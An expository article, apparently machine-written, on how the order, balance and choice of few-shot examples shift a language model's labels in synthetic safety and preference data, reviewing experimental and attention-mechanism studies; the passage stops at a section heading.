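# How the choice of few-shot examples distorts value judgements in synthetic alignment data

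## How examples in a prompt become part of training data

Synthetic alignment data is text written or labelled by a language model that developers use to train other models to refuse some requests, prefer one answer over another, or flag harmful messages. Much of it is produced with prompts that contain a few worked examples. A developer who wants a model to sort requests into acceptable and harmful ones, for instance, will often show it four labelled requests and then ask it to label a fifth. The four examples are meant to explain the task, but they can also change the fifth label for reasons unrelated to that request. Once the label goes into a training set, another model may learn from it.

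### From the next word to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication, a decomposition that the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) takes as its starting point:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

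Each token's probability depends on all the text before it. A prompt affects the output only by being part of that text. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, defined few-shot prompting as giving a model several inputs with their answers, followed by one input without an answer for the model to complete. Each input with its answer is an exemplar. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 exemplars, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. A prompt with an instruction and no exemplars is "zero-shot". Few-shot prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the older method, changes them and typically needs thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

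An invented 4-shot prompt, meaning one with four exemplars, might run like this:

```
Mark each request as safe or unsafe.

Request: How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?
Label: safe

Request: Write a message that will scare my ex into answering me.
Label: unsafe

Request: Which cleaning products should I never mix?
Label: safe

Request: How can I read my sister's texts without her noticing?
Label: unsafe

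Request: My grandmother died last month. How do I get into her email account?
Label:
```

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) divide such a prompt into its format (here the words "Request:" and "Label:" and the line breaks), its set of exemplars, and their order. The labels are balanced, with two exemplars each. Whoever wrote the prompt had to put one exemplar last, just before the new request, and here it is an unsafe one.

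"Safe" and "unsafe" are the label words, the words that stand for the classes. Developers choose them with some care. Brown and colleagues gave the two classes of a yes-or-no task meaningful names such as "True" and "False" rather than 0 and 1. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used "safe" and "unsafe" in *Llama Guard*, a paper on a safety filter from Meta. They chose words that are each a single token in their model's vocabulary so that they could take the filter's score directly from the probability of the first token it produced.

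Suppose the model, at the final "Label:", gives "safe" a probability of 0.54 and "unsafe" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over every other token. The usual procedure ignores the remainder and rescales the two label words to sum to one, which makes the request 60% safe and 40% unsafe. The log-odds carry the same information in a form that is easier to compare across prompts:

$$\ell=\log\frac{p(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{safe}\mid\text{prompt})}=\log\frac{0.36}{0.54}\approx-0.41$$

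Zero means the model is undecided, a positive number means "unsafe", and $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns the log-odds back into the probability of "unsafe". Real classifiers use close variants. Google's ShieldGemma team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), asked its model whether a text violates a policy and computed the probability of a violation from the log-likelihoods (LL) of the tokens "Yes" and "No":

$$\frac{\exp(\mathrm{LL}(\text{Yes})/T)+\alpha}{\exp(\mathrm{LL}(\text{Yes})/T)+\exp(\mathrm{LL}(\text{No})/T)+2\alpha}$$

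With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the values the team used in its main comparison, this reduces to the log-odds conversion. A larger $T$ shrinks the log-odds towards zero, and a larger $\alpha$ pulls the probability towards one half.

Log-odds make it easy to see which cases are at risk. Say that some change in the prompt adds 0.8 to the log-odds of every request. A request that stood at −4 moves to −3.2, and its probability of being unsafe goes from about 2% to about 4%, which nobody would notice. The grandmother's email account moves from −0.41 to 0.39, or from 40% to 60%, and the verdict flips. People would disagree about that request too. (Is the user an executor or a nosy cousin?)

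Developers do not always look at the log-odds. For classification, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current Claude models, recommends giving the model a fixed list of valid labels, from which it returns one. Requests with log-odds of −0.4 and −4 are then both labelled "safe", and a change to the prompt has no visible effect until it moves some request's log-odds across zero. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the label word depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. To find out how the model leans overall, a developer has to run the same prompt many times and count the labels.

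### What the labels train

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text as harmful or acceptable, usually as a filter around a chatbot. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides this task into prompt moderation, which classifies the user's request, and response moderation, which classifies the chatbot's reply given that request. Most modern guard models are themselves language models and output their label as a next token. Guard models are trained on labelled texts. For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team, which attacks models to find their faults, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses.

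A reward model scores responses, and developers use the score to train another model towards responses that rate highly. Its training data are preferences. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) defines a preference as a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The standard way to learn from such data, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

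$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The gap between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that one is chosen over the other, so a labeller's lean towards one answer can be measured on the same scale as the reward gap learned from its choices.

People used to supply nearly all of these labels, at high cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rules of thumb of three annotators per pair and two to five dollars per comparison. It puts the cost of using a language model at about a tenth of that, with 85–90% agreement with humans. A finished set has 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, so labelling even the smallest by hand costs at least $200,000.

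In *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI argued for using a model for reasons besides cost: it could cut the cycle of revising a content policy from months to hours, human moderators interpret detailed policies differently from one another, and constant exposure to harmful material wears them down. OpenAI also suggested fine-tuning a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels, which turns those labels directly into training data.

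Some kinds of harm are also too rare to collect. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI and hateful threats in 0.017%. Having a model write examples is much quicker than having an annotator read 100,000 such prompts to find about 40 involving self-harm and 17 containing hateful threats.

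A language model that writes training texts is a generator, and one that assigns labels or preferences is a labeller. How much human work they replace varies widely. The ShieldGemma team had models write most of its texts but sent the ones it selected to three human raters and took the majority vote. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human-verified labels guide the models that label further preference pairs. Astroware AI went much further in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier whose 1.23 million training records come from a pipeline driven by a written policy. Its generator writes a harmful request together with a harmless one on the same topic, so each text has its intended label from the start. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a single model, Claude Opus 5, generated the texts, rewrote them and scored them. When Anthropic published a new constitution (a statement of the values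 it wants its model to have) in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses.

### Where exemplars enter the pipeline

Exemplars can get into such a pipeline when a model generates the texts. Suppose a model is given the two unsafe requests from the invented prompt, about the ex and the sister's phone, and asked for fifty more of the same kind. Both involve pressure on someone the user knows, so the model could reasonably take that as the pattern and might never write about fraud or weapons. Markov and colleagues used roughly this method for their rarest subcategories. They built few-shot prompts from undesired texts they already had, sent the output to be labelled, and inspected it by hand to avoid amplifying bias. In a separate experiment they skipped the labelling and marked a generated text as undesired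 if all the exemplars in its prompt were undesired, so the exemplars determined the label as well as the text.

Some cases are less obvious. To make its classifier fairer, ShieldGemma used a few-shot prompted model to swap identity terms in its training texts, such as one nationality for another, then kept the original labels and had people remove the bad rewrites. HaloGuard gives its generator real prompts whose length, tone and vocabulary it should imitate. These prompts demonstrate a style and contain no answer to copy, so they are not exemplars in the strict sense, but someone still has to select them.

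The invented prompt can be used unchanged to label texts. A developer puts each new request in the last slot and stores the answer. If the prompt stays fixed for a million requests, the same four exemplars precede every one of them, with the unsafe one at the end, and whatever influence they have is present in every record. Careless human annotators often make different mistakes, so a majority vote removes some of them. Running the same prompt three times and taking a vote would leave the exemplars' influence in place. When Brown and colleagues evaluated GPT-3, they drew new exemplars at random for each test item. Doing this in a labelling pipeline would vary the direction of the influence from label to label, though it would not make any single label more trustworthy.

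To produce training data for a reward model, the labeller chooses between two responses. Each exemplar then consists of a request, responses A and B, and the letter of the better one. For the grandmother's account, response A might refuse and response B might explain how email providers deal with the accounts of customers who have died. The label words are "A" and "B", and the label balance is the share of exemplars whose answer is "A". A labeller may also favour whichever response comes first, a position bias that can arise even without exemplars in the prompt. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used exemplars like these to prompt a model to choose the less harmful response, and trained a reward model partly on its choices.

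If the developer stores only the winning label, a shift in the log-odds changes the data only when it flips the verdict. Storing the probability itself as the training target, known as a soft label, also records shifts that don't flip the verdict, such as a move from 40% to 48%.

### Distortion and intended steering

Exemplars are supposed to change what a model does. Inan and colleagues describe prompts that adapt Llama Guard to a policy it was not trained on. These prompts include two to four exemplars for each category of harm, some unsafe and some safe, with the safe ones chosen because they are borderline. The exemplars are meant to change the model's verdicts. Anthropic recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, but also advises developers to vary them enough that Claude does not pick up "unintended patterns". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot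 examples* gives nearly the same warning and recommends adding clear instructions.

Distortion is an unintended change in a verdict caused by the selection, order or label balance of the exemplars, while the standard the developer means to convey stays the same. Zhao and colleagues named two tendencies that would produce it: majority-label bias, which favours the most common label among the exemplars, and recency bias, which favours the label nearest the end. They also named common-token bias, which favours words that are frequent in the pretraining text and can occur without exemplars.

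Distortion is easy to identify when only the order of the examples changes. The four examples contain the same information about safety whichever comes last, so if swapping the knife example with the one about the sister's phone reverses the judgement about the grandmother's account, the order has distorted that judgement.

Label balance is nearly as clear, but an uneven balance could be informative. If three of four examples are labelled unsafe, a sensible reader might infer that most incoming requests are unsafe and judge a borderline case accordingly. Whether that counts as distortion depends on whether the developer intended the examples to show how common unsafe requests are. A developer who used whatever four examples were at hand presumably did not.

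Selection is harder, because different exemplars can express different standards. Suppose the developer replaces the sister's phone with a request to log in to a dead father's bank account, marked "unsafe". The new exemplar bears directly on the grandmother's email, so a stricter verdict there looks like successful steering. If the replacement is instead a request for a forged parking permit, also marked "unsafe", the prompt contains nothing new about dead relatives' accounts, and a changed verdict would be suspicious. No sharp line separates these two replacements. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing many sets of exemplars at random from one pool that people have labelled under one policy. All the sets are then meant to convey the same standard, so differences in the verdicts on the same request count as distortion.

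Distortion only requires that a model answers the same request differently under two prompts with the same intended standard, so researchers can measure it even where people do not agree on the right answer. A distorted verdict can still be correct, since an order of examples that pushes the model towards "unsafe" will make some verdicts agree better with human labels. A model can also give the same wrong verdict under every order, which is an error without distortion from the order.

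## Controlled experiments on the order and balance of examples

Zhao and colleagues tested how the order of exemplars affects accuracy on SST-2, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They used the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, kept the wording of the prompt fixed, drew ten random sets of four exemplars, and measured accuracy under all 24 orders of each set. Rearranging the exemplars could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, to 93.4%, which was close to the best results then achieved on the task.

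Order mattered as much as the choice of exemplars, and sometimes more. Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 further prompt formats, from question-and-answer layouts to imitation web pages. Some raised average accuracy, but accuracy still depended heavily on which exemplars were used. Accuracy also varied widely with 16 exemplars, and could do so in larger versions of GPT-3.

### Three biases in GPT-3

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues counted how often the model gave each answer rather than how often it was correct. On a test set that is half positive, an unbiased model should answer "positive" about half the time. If changing one feature of the prompt moves that share away from half, that feature is responsible for the bias.

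GPT-3 showed majority-label bias when the label balance changed. It answered "positive" far too often when the prompt had more positive exemplars than negative ones, and "negative" far too often when it had more negative ones. In the extreme case of a single exemplar, GPT-3 frequently repeated that exemplar's label, so adding one exemplar could lower accuracy. On DBPedia, where the task is to classify a short text into one of 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no exemplars to 25.9% with one.

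Recency bias shows up when the balance stays the same and only the order changes. After two positive exemplars followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 was strongly biased towards "negative". Zhao and colleagues also tested recency bias against majority-label bias by giving three positive exemplars and then one negative. The last exemplar outweighed the three before it, and nearly 90% of the answers were "negative".

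A bias of that size severely limits accuracy by itself. If a model labels 90 out of 100 sentences "negative" and 50 of them are positive, it can get at most 10 of the positive ones right. It therefore mislabels at least four in five positive sentences, including some that are not borderline, and its accuracy cannot exceed 60%.

The model may still be able to tell good reviews from bad ones. For one prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "positive" a high probability even for many negative reviews, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy with the same probabilities. In log-odds, 68% is about 0.75, which is close to the invented push of 0.8 that flipped the verdict on the grandmother's email account. Zhao and colleagues found that the biases usually amount to a simple shift of this kind, and their correction, contextual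 calibration, relies on it.

The same tendencies appear when the model can answer with any word. In a fact-retrieval task called LAMA the model completes statements such as "Obama was born in". With four exemplars in the prompt, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated an answer from one of them, although repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time. The model overused the answers of the first and second exemplars by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those of the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1. (These add up to more than the overall excess, presumably because two exemplars can share an answer.)

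Common-token bias appeared in LAMA too, where GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one. On DBPedia, whose 14 topics are equally frequent, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.67) between how often GPT-3 chose each topic without exemplars and how common the topic's name is in Google's count of words in books. Because this bias comes from the label words, rearranging the exemplars cannot remove it. A developer who picks a common word for one class and a rare word for the other has probably biased the model toward the common word before writing any exemplars.

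### Orders that suit one model and fail another

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for a general rule about which example orders to avoid, as there could be if recency bias worked the same way everywhere. They took two positive and two negative examples from SST-2 and tested all 24 orders on four sizes of the older GPT-2 and on GPT-3 models from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. With the right order, even the largest GPT-2 passed 90% accuracy, about as good as models trained on more than 60,000 labelled sentences.

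An order that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. With one order, the largest GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the second largest scored 51.6%. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders for each model and computed correlations between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The correlation between the smallest and largest GPT-3 was 0.05. Even when only the pattern of labels was considered (two negatives then two positives, strict alternation, and so on), which of the six possible patterns worked well varied between models.

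That fits badly with a simple warning against ending on two exemplars of the same class, but it is compatible with the shift. Suppose the bias from the label words and the bias from the exemplars add up in the log-odds. A model that already favours "positive" then does best with an order that favours "negative", and a model with the opposite bias needs the opposite order. The ranking of patterns could therefore be reversed between two models with the same recency bias. As this account would predict, Lu and colleagues found that most failing orders produced very lopsided answers. But when they applied contextual calibration to the largest GPT-2, accuracy rose while the variation between orders stayed high, so order must do something besides shifting every answer by the same amount.

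Larger models gave more consistent results on only some tasks. Lu and colleagues reported the standard deviation (how far results typically fall from their average) over several sets of examples and many orders of each. For sentiment, it was 10.7 percentage points in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 in the 175-billion-parameter one. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. It averaged 71.2% over all the orders and 81.1% over the best four orders for each set.

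Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the exemplars with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The exemplars apparently helped largely by showing the models what the inputs look like and which answers are available. This result is consistent with the biases in GPT-3, because random labels also have a balance and an order. It also means that good accuracy is weak evidence that a model has picked up the standard its exemplars were meant to convey.

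### Newer models

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are long out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, repeated the comparison of order and selection on 15 newer models. Fourteen were open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and the last was GPT-5-nano, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. For each task they took ten sets of exemplars and put each set through ten random rearrangements, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies. Writing $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy with set $i$ in arrangement $j$, they defined order sensitivity as

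$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\operatorname{std}(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,10})$$

Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across arrangements of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across sets for one arrangement, averaged over the arrangements. Changing the set normally changes the order too, so Li and colleagues first sorted every set alphabetically, by label and then by text, and applied the same ten rearrangements to each sorted set.

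Across all models and tasks, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity 2.25, so replacing every example made only about 14% more difference than shuffling the same ones. GPT-5-nano was one of two models that reacted more to order than to selection, at 2.34 points against 1.98. Larger models were generally steadier, but not always. In the Qwen2.5 family, order sensitivity fell from 2.23 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.19 at 7 billion, but in Llama 3 the 8-billion-parameter model had the highest order sensitivity of three, at 2.77. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another set.

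*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) includes a small test of exemplar order on two bigger commercial models, Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 and Gemini Flash 3, although the audit mostly concerns the order of other things, such as answer options, documents and images. Paruchuri and colleagues counted a "flip" whenever a model's answer to an item changed at least once across six orders of the exemplars. Flips occurred on 0 to 0.5% of 200 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 32 to 54% of 156 items from HumanEval, where the model writes short programs.

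Paruchuri and colleagues explain the gap by the type of task, because a mathematics problem has one right answer, whereas many programs can do the same job and the exemplars' order may decide which one the model writes. That effect of order is plausible, but their test can't establish it, because models sometimes change their answers when the prompt stays the same. For some other kinds of order, they measured this randomness by sending the identical prompt six times. When they shuffled passages of evidence for difficult medical questions, Gemini Pro changed its answer on 20% of items and Gemini Flash on 21%. With the passages left in place, the models still changed their answers on 11% and 15%, so more than half of the apparent order effect occurred without any change of order. They ran no such control for exemplars, so an unknown part of the 32 to 54% is ordinary randomness. They moved the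 result to an appendix as a finding about two Gemini models only.

### Why the figures do not line up

The four studies measured different things, so their results do not establish that the problem has declined steeply. The results include a difference of 39 points in 2021, a typical variation of 2 points in 2025 and almost no flips on mathematics in 2026.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Exemplars | Measure | Result |
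|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | film-review sentiment | 4 | lowest and highest accuracy | 54.3% and 93.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3, 2.7 and 175 billion parameters | film-review sentiment | 4 | standard deviation over sets and orders | 10.7 and 0.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-5-nano | topics, exam questions, mathematics | 8 to 28 | standard deviation over 10 orders, averaged | 2.0 points |
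| Paruchuri and colleagues | Gemini Pro 3.1 and Flash 3 | mathematics; code | few-shot | items with any change over 6 orders | 0–0.5%; 32–54% |

The gap between the best and worst result is always larger than the standard deviation, and it grows with the number of orders tried. If accuracies followed a bell curve, the gap would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations for 24 orders and 3.1 for ten. The 39-point gap from 2021 then implies a standard deviation of roughly 10, close to the 10.7 that Lu and colleagues found for the same model and task. The 2025 standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points across ten orders. On this rough conversion, the 2021 standard deviation is five times the 2025 one, whereas comparing 39 with 2 directly would suggest a factor of twenty.

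Even the factor of five combines differences in time, model and task. The largest GPT-3 was already steadier on sentiment in 2021 than the average model was on its tasks in 2025. Both studies used DBPedia and a news-sorting task called AG News. On these the largest GPT-3 had standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.7 points, and the newer models averaged 2.7 on both. The newer models were mostly far smaller and were given more exemplars, so this doesn't show that models became less steady, but it doesn't show a steady improvement either.

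Labels can also change without affecting accuracy. Two orders that each score 90% on a two-class task may agree on every item, or they may make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 20% of items. A difference in accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on how many labels changed. The changed labels matter more to someone building a training set, since the order determines which texts are mislabelled. Flip rates count changed labels directly, but a flip rate over six orders will usually exceed the disagreement between any particular two.

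### When order matters less, and when it matters more

All of Li and colleagues' classification tasks have more than two classes, whereas a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" has only two. The best evidence on two-class tasks points to smaller effects. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) argue in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* that some of the variation earlier researchers attributed to order came from other sources. Shuffling one fixed set of examples shows how much order matters for that set, which may be unusually sensitive to order.

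Their remedy was to vary order ten times while everything else stayed fixed, then repeat this under 20 random settings of everything else, meaning the choice of exemplars, the pool they came from and the split of the data. They summarised each factor in a score:

$$\text{importance}=\frac{c-m}{g}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation that the factor causes, averaged over the 20 settings; $m$ is the standard deviation between the averages of those settings; and $g$ is the standard deviation when everything varies at once. A score above zero means the factor causes more variation than all the others together.

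The correction greatly reduced the measured effect of order for Google's Flan-T5 on SST-2. Shuffling the exemplars gave a standard deviation of 3.01 points of F1 (a score that, like accuracy, reaches 100 for perfect answers) with a single fixed setting, but 0.87 when averaged over 20 settings. All four models that Pecher and colleagues prompted this way had negative importance scores for order on SST-2, between −0.16 and −0.53. The average score for order was −0.28 over three two-class tasks and 0.16 on tasks with more classes. The choice of exemplars was the most important factor overall, with an average score of 0.25.

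Order can still matter when its score is negative. For Flan-T5, order contributed 0.87 points of variation, compared with 2.24 when everything varied, and a developer who has settled on one set of exemplars still has to put them in some order. The finding also depended on the wording of the prompt. Pecher and colleagues had tuned their main format, and with three more minimal formats, order became important in many cases even after the correction, though less so for the two larger of the models they compared in this way. None of the models they prompted had more than 13 billion parameters. Still, their design is the more careful one, and their results suggest that the 39-point difference was a bad case for one small model. Careful designs are not the norm in this area. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024), the same researchers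 found 415 papers that deal with such random effects, 254 of which only acknowledge them.

A more recent two-class result is less reassuring than it looks. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B four exemplars, either from SST-2 or from a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. They measured the loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Across random orders of the exemplars, the standard deviation of the loss was about 11% of its average. They called the effect relatively minor and left order out of their analysis.

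However, the average loss is a poor measure of bias towards one label. A shift towards "negative" raises the loss on positive reviews and lowers it on negative ones, and the two effects largely cancel. Suppose the model gives the right answer log-odds of 2 on every review, and a particular order of examples shifts them all by 0.5 towards "negative". The average loss rises by only about 10%, but the same shift would give a review on which the model was undecided a 62% probability of being labelled "negative". Zhang and colleagues' figure is equally compatible with a shift of that size and with almost none.

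In 2021, adding exemplars to dilute the influence of any one of them didn't work. Zhao and colleagues still saw high variation with 16 exemplars, and Lu and colleagues found that variation sometimes grew as they added exemplars to GPT-2's prompts. Pecher and colleagues found that the number of exemplars had no consistent effect on the importance of their order, although it did make their selection less important as it grew. Current models can take in far longer prompts. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 exemplars and measured the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders. It stayed low on classification tasks, in line with earlier findings by other groups that order matters less as exemplars are added. This is compatible with Pecher and colleagues' result, because their importance scores measure order's share of the variation, which can stay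 the same while the total variation shrinks.

On reasoning tasks, by contrast, results varied more between orders as Chung and colleagues added more exemplars, each containing a worked solution as well as an answer. This happened with both ordinary models and models trained to reason at length before answering, and it happened again with a fresh set of exemplars.

They attribute this to the model using the two kinds of exemplar differently. In classification, it can look for exemplars that resemble the new case and copy their label, so order hardly matters. Order matters more with worked solutions because an early one affects what the model learns from a later one. A separate test supports this distinction. When Chung and colleagues filled the prompt with the exemplars most similar to each new question, accuracy improved at sorting banking customers' questions by topic. On geometry, number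 theory and questions about detective stories, similar exemplars did worse than dissimilar ones, perhaps because problems that look alike, as in geometry, can need different methods.

Judging whether a request is harmful resembles both classification and reasoning tasks. The answer is one of a few label words, as in classification, so the model's judgements might well stay stable when a long list of requests with only labels is shuffled. But a developer may also write a rationale into each exemplar, explaining for instance why a request to read a sister's texts is unsafe, and ask the model to reason in the same way before it answers. Such a prompt more closely resembles the reasoning tasks, where adding exemplars made the order matter more.

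## Studies of what happens inside the model

Researchers can measure a bias from a model's answers alone, but to find its cause they have to examine the calculations that produce those answers. Most language models are transformers, which hold a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and update it layer by layer. A model has hundreds of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A bias towards one label can arise in either component.

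### How labels share a head's attention

Before the model answers, an attention head gives every position so far a score $s_j$, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the information $v_j$ found at each position in proportion to its weight:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The weights always sum to one, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. If we consider only the four label words in the invented prompt with the grandmother's email account, and their scores are equal, each has a quarter of the weight, and "safe" and "unsafe" tie. If the developer deletes one of the safe exemplars, "unsafe" has two thirds of the weight, which would produce majority-label bias. If all four exemplars stay but each label's score is 0.2 higher than the one before, the weights become 18%, 22%, 27% and 33%. "Unsafe" then has 55% of the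 weight, or 60% if both unsafe exemplars come last, which would produce recency bias.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for this pattern in two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They used five sentence-classification tasks, including hate-speech detection, and replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar" so that the models could not rely on the labels' meanings. In each model they found six heads that supported "foo" and six that supported "bar". When they set the six heads for the correct label to zero, average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 24.4%, so these heads largely determined the answer.

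Yu and Ananiadou then took prompts with two "bar" exemplars followed by two "foo" exemplars, where the right answer was "foo", and removed the last exemplar. In both models, the total weight on "foo" fell and the weight on "bar" rose. Some of this shift is arithmetic, since removing any position from the sum raises the share of the rest. An intervention gives better evidence that the weights affect the answers. When they amplified the contribution of the rarer label, the change in accuracy caused by a missing exemplar shrank by 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J.

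To test recency, Yu and Ananiadou moved the two "foo" exemplars from the end of the prompt to the beginning, and the weight on "foo" fell. Transformers encode each token's position, and this position encoding affects the attention scores. When they removed its effect from the twelve heads, weight shifted from nearby labels to distant ones. However, the variation in accuracy between exemplar orders fell by only 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J, so most of the order effect remained. They suspect the remainder comes from earlier layers, where the final position may already have absorbed more information from nearby exemplars than from distant ones, but they left this for future work.

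Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, found a clearly recency-biased head in Llama-2 7B. They gave the model one positive and one negative film review as exemplars, followed by each of 40 test sentences. One head in layer 16 put much more weight on the last exemplar regardless of the test sentence, even when they swapped the exemplars. Another head in the same layer weighted the two positions about equally and usually gave more weight to the exemplar whose label was correct for the test sentence. Its weights alone would have classified 35 of the 40 sentences correctly. A model can therefore contain both a good classifier and a position-driven bias.

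Newer models also have heads that counteract recency bias. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) disabled heads in three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and compared the effect with that of disabling random heads from the same layers. In Qwen3-4B, about 90 "reader" heads copy labels from exemplars that resemble the new sentence, favouring later ones. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. Disabling the brakes made the model prefer whichever label came last.

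The brakes cancel the bias only on average. Shuffling twelve exemplars left the mean log-odds of the correct label unchanged, but on half of the prompts it shifted the log-odds by more than 1, enough to flip a borderline verdict. The remaining recency bias depends on the balance between readers and brakes. If that balance varies between models, it may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found that a good exemplar order for one model was often bad for another.

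Gao and Gao's measurements also suggest that each extra exemplar with the same label adds less attention to that label than the one before. When two of twelve exemplars matched the class of the new sentence, the most selective attention heads put about 45% of their attention on the matching labels. When six matched, they put 60 to 80% there, so tripling the number of matching exemplars less than doubled the attention.

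The order effect also depends on how well the model already knows the task. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) compared all 24 orders of the exemplars on eight types of task, and recency effects were 43% stronger on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge. Many failures occurred because the model attended to the wrong recent exemplar and copied its answer. Applying a company's own content policy, with distinctions that appear nowhere else, may be closer to these unfamiliar tasks than classifying film reviews is.

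### Left-to-right processing

Most language models use causal attention, so each position can draw on earlier text but not on later text. In the invented prompt, the model processes the kitchen-knife request without any information about the other three, but it can interpret the request about the sister's phone using all the earlier ones. Shuffling the exemplars therefore changes how the model represents each of them, as well as how far each is from the new request. This could explain why Lu and colleagues still found large differences between orders after correcting for a uniform shift towards one label.

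The most detailed evidence that causal attention makes order matter comes from moving a reading passage relative to the question and answer options, not from reordering few-shot examples. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options. With the passage last, the models did little better than with no passage. Models that can attend in both directions throughout the text showed almost no gap.

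Ok and Lee then intervened on both prompt orders. With the passage first, they blocked attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell by 26.8 points. With the passage last, they replaced the model's internal representations of the options with those from the passage-first prompt (a method called activation patching), and accuracy rose by 6.0 points, about two fifths of the original gap. Blocking left accuracy 12 points below that of the passage-last prompt, so it must have disrupted more than a change of order does. Both results still support their explanation that the model processes the options less well without access to the passage. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the gap, presumably because the reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it.

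*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that models with causal attention are more sensitive to the order of exemplars than "prefix" models, in which every part of the prompt can draw on every other part. The tests used a five-class sentiment task and a set of exam questions. This comparison is weaker evidence than an intervention within one model, because different models usually also differ in their training.

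Causal attention may also give the first exemplar extra influence. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), early text feeds into everything after it, so its influence builds up over the layers, while position encodings pull attention towards nearby text. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, derived that these two effects together often produce a U-shaped profile, in which the beginning and end of a prompt matter most. Their predictions closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. If exemplars follow the same profile, the first one is a concern as well as the last. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, removed both sources of bias between documents and improved results on several tasks, including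 grading other models' answers, but they also did not rearrange exemplars.

### Preferences between label words

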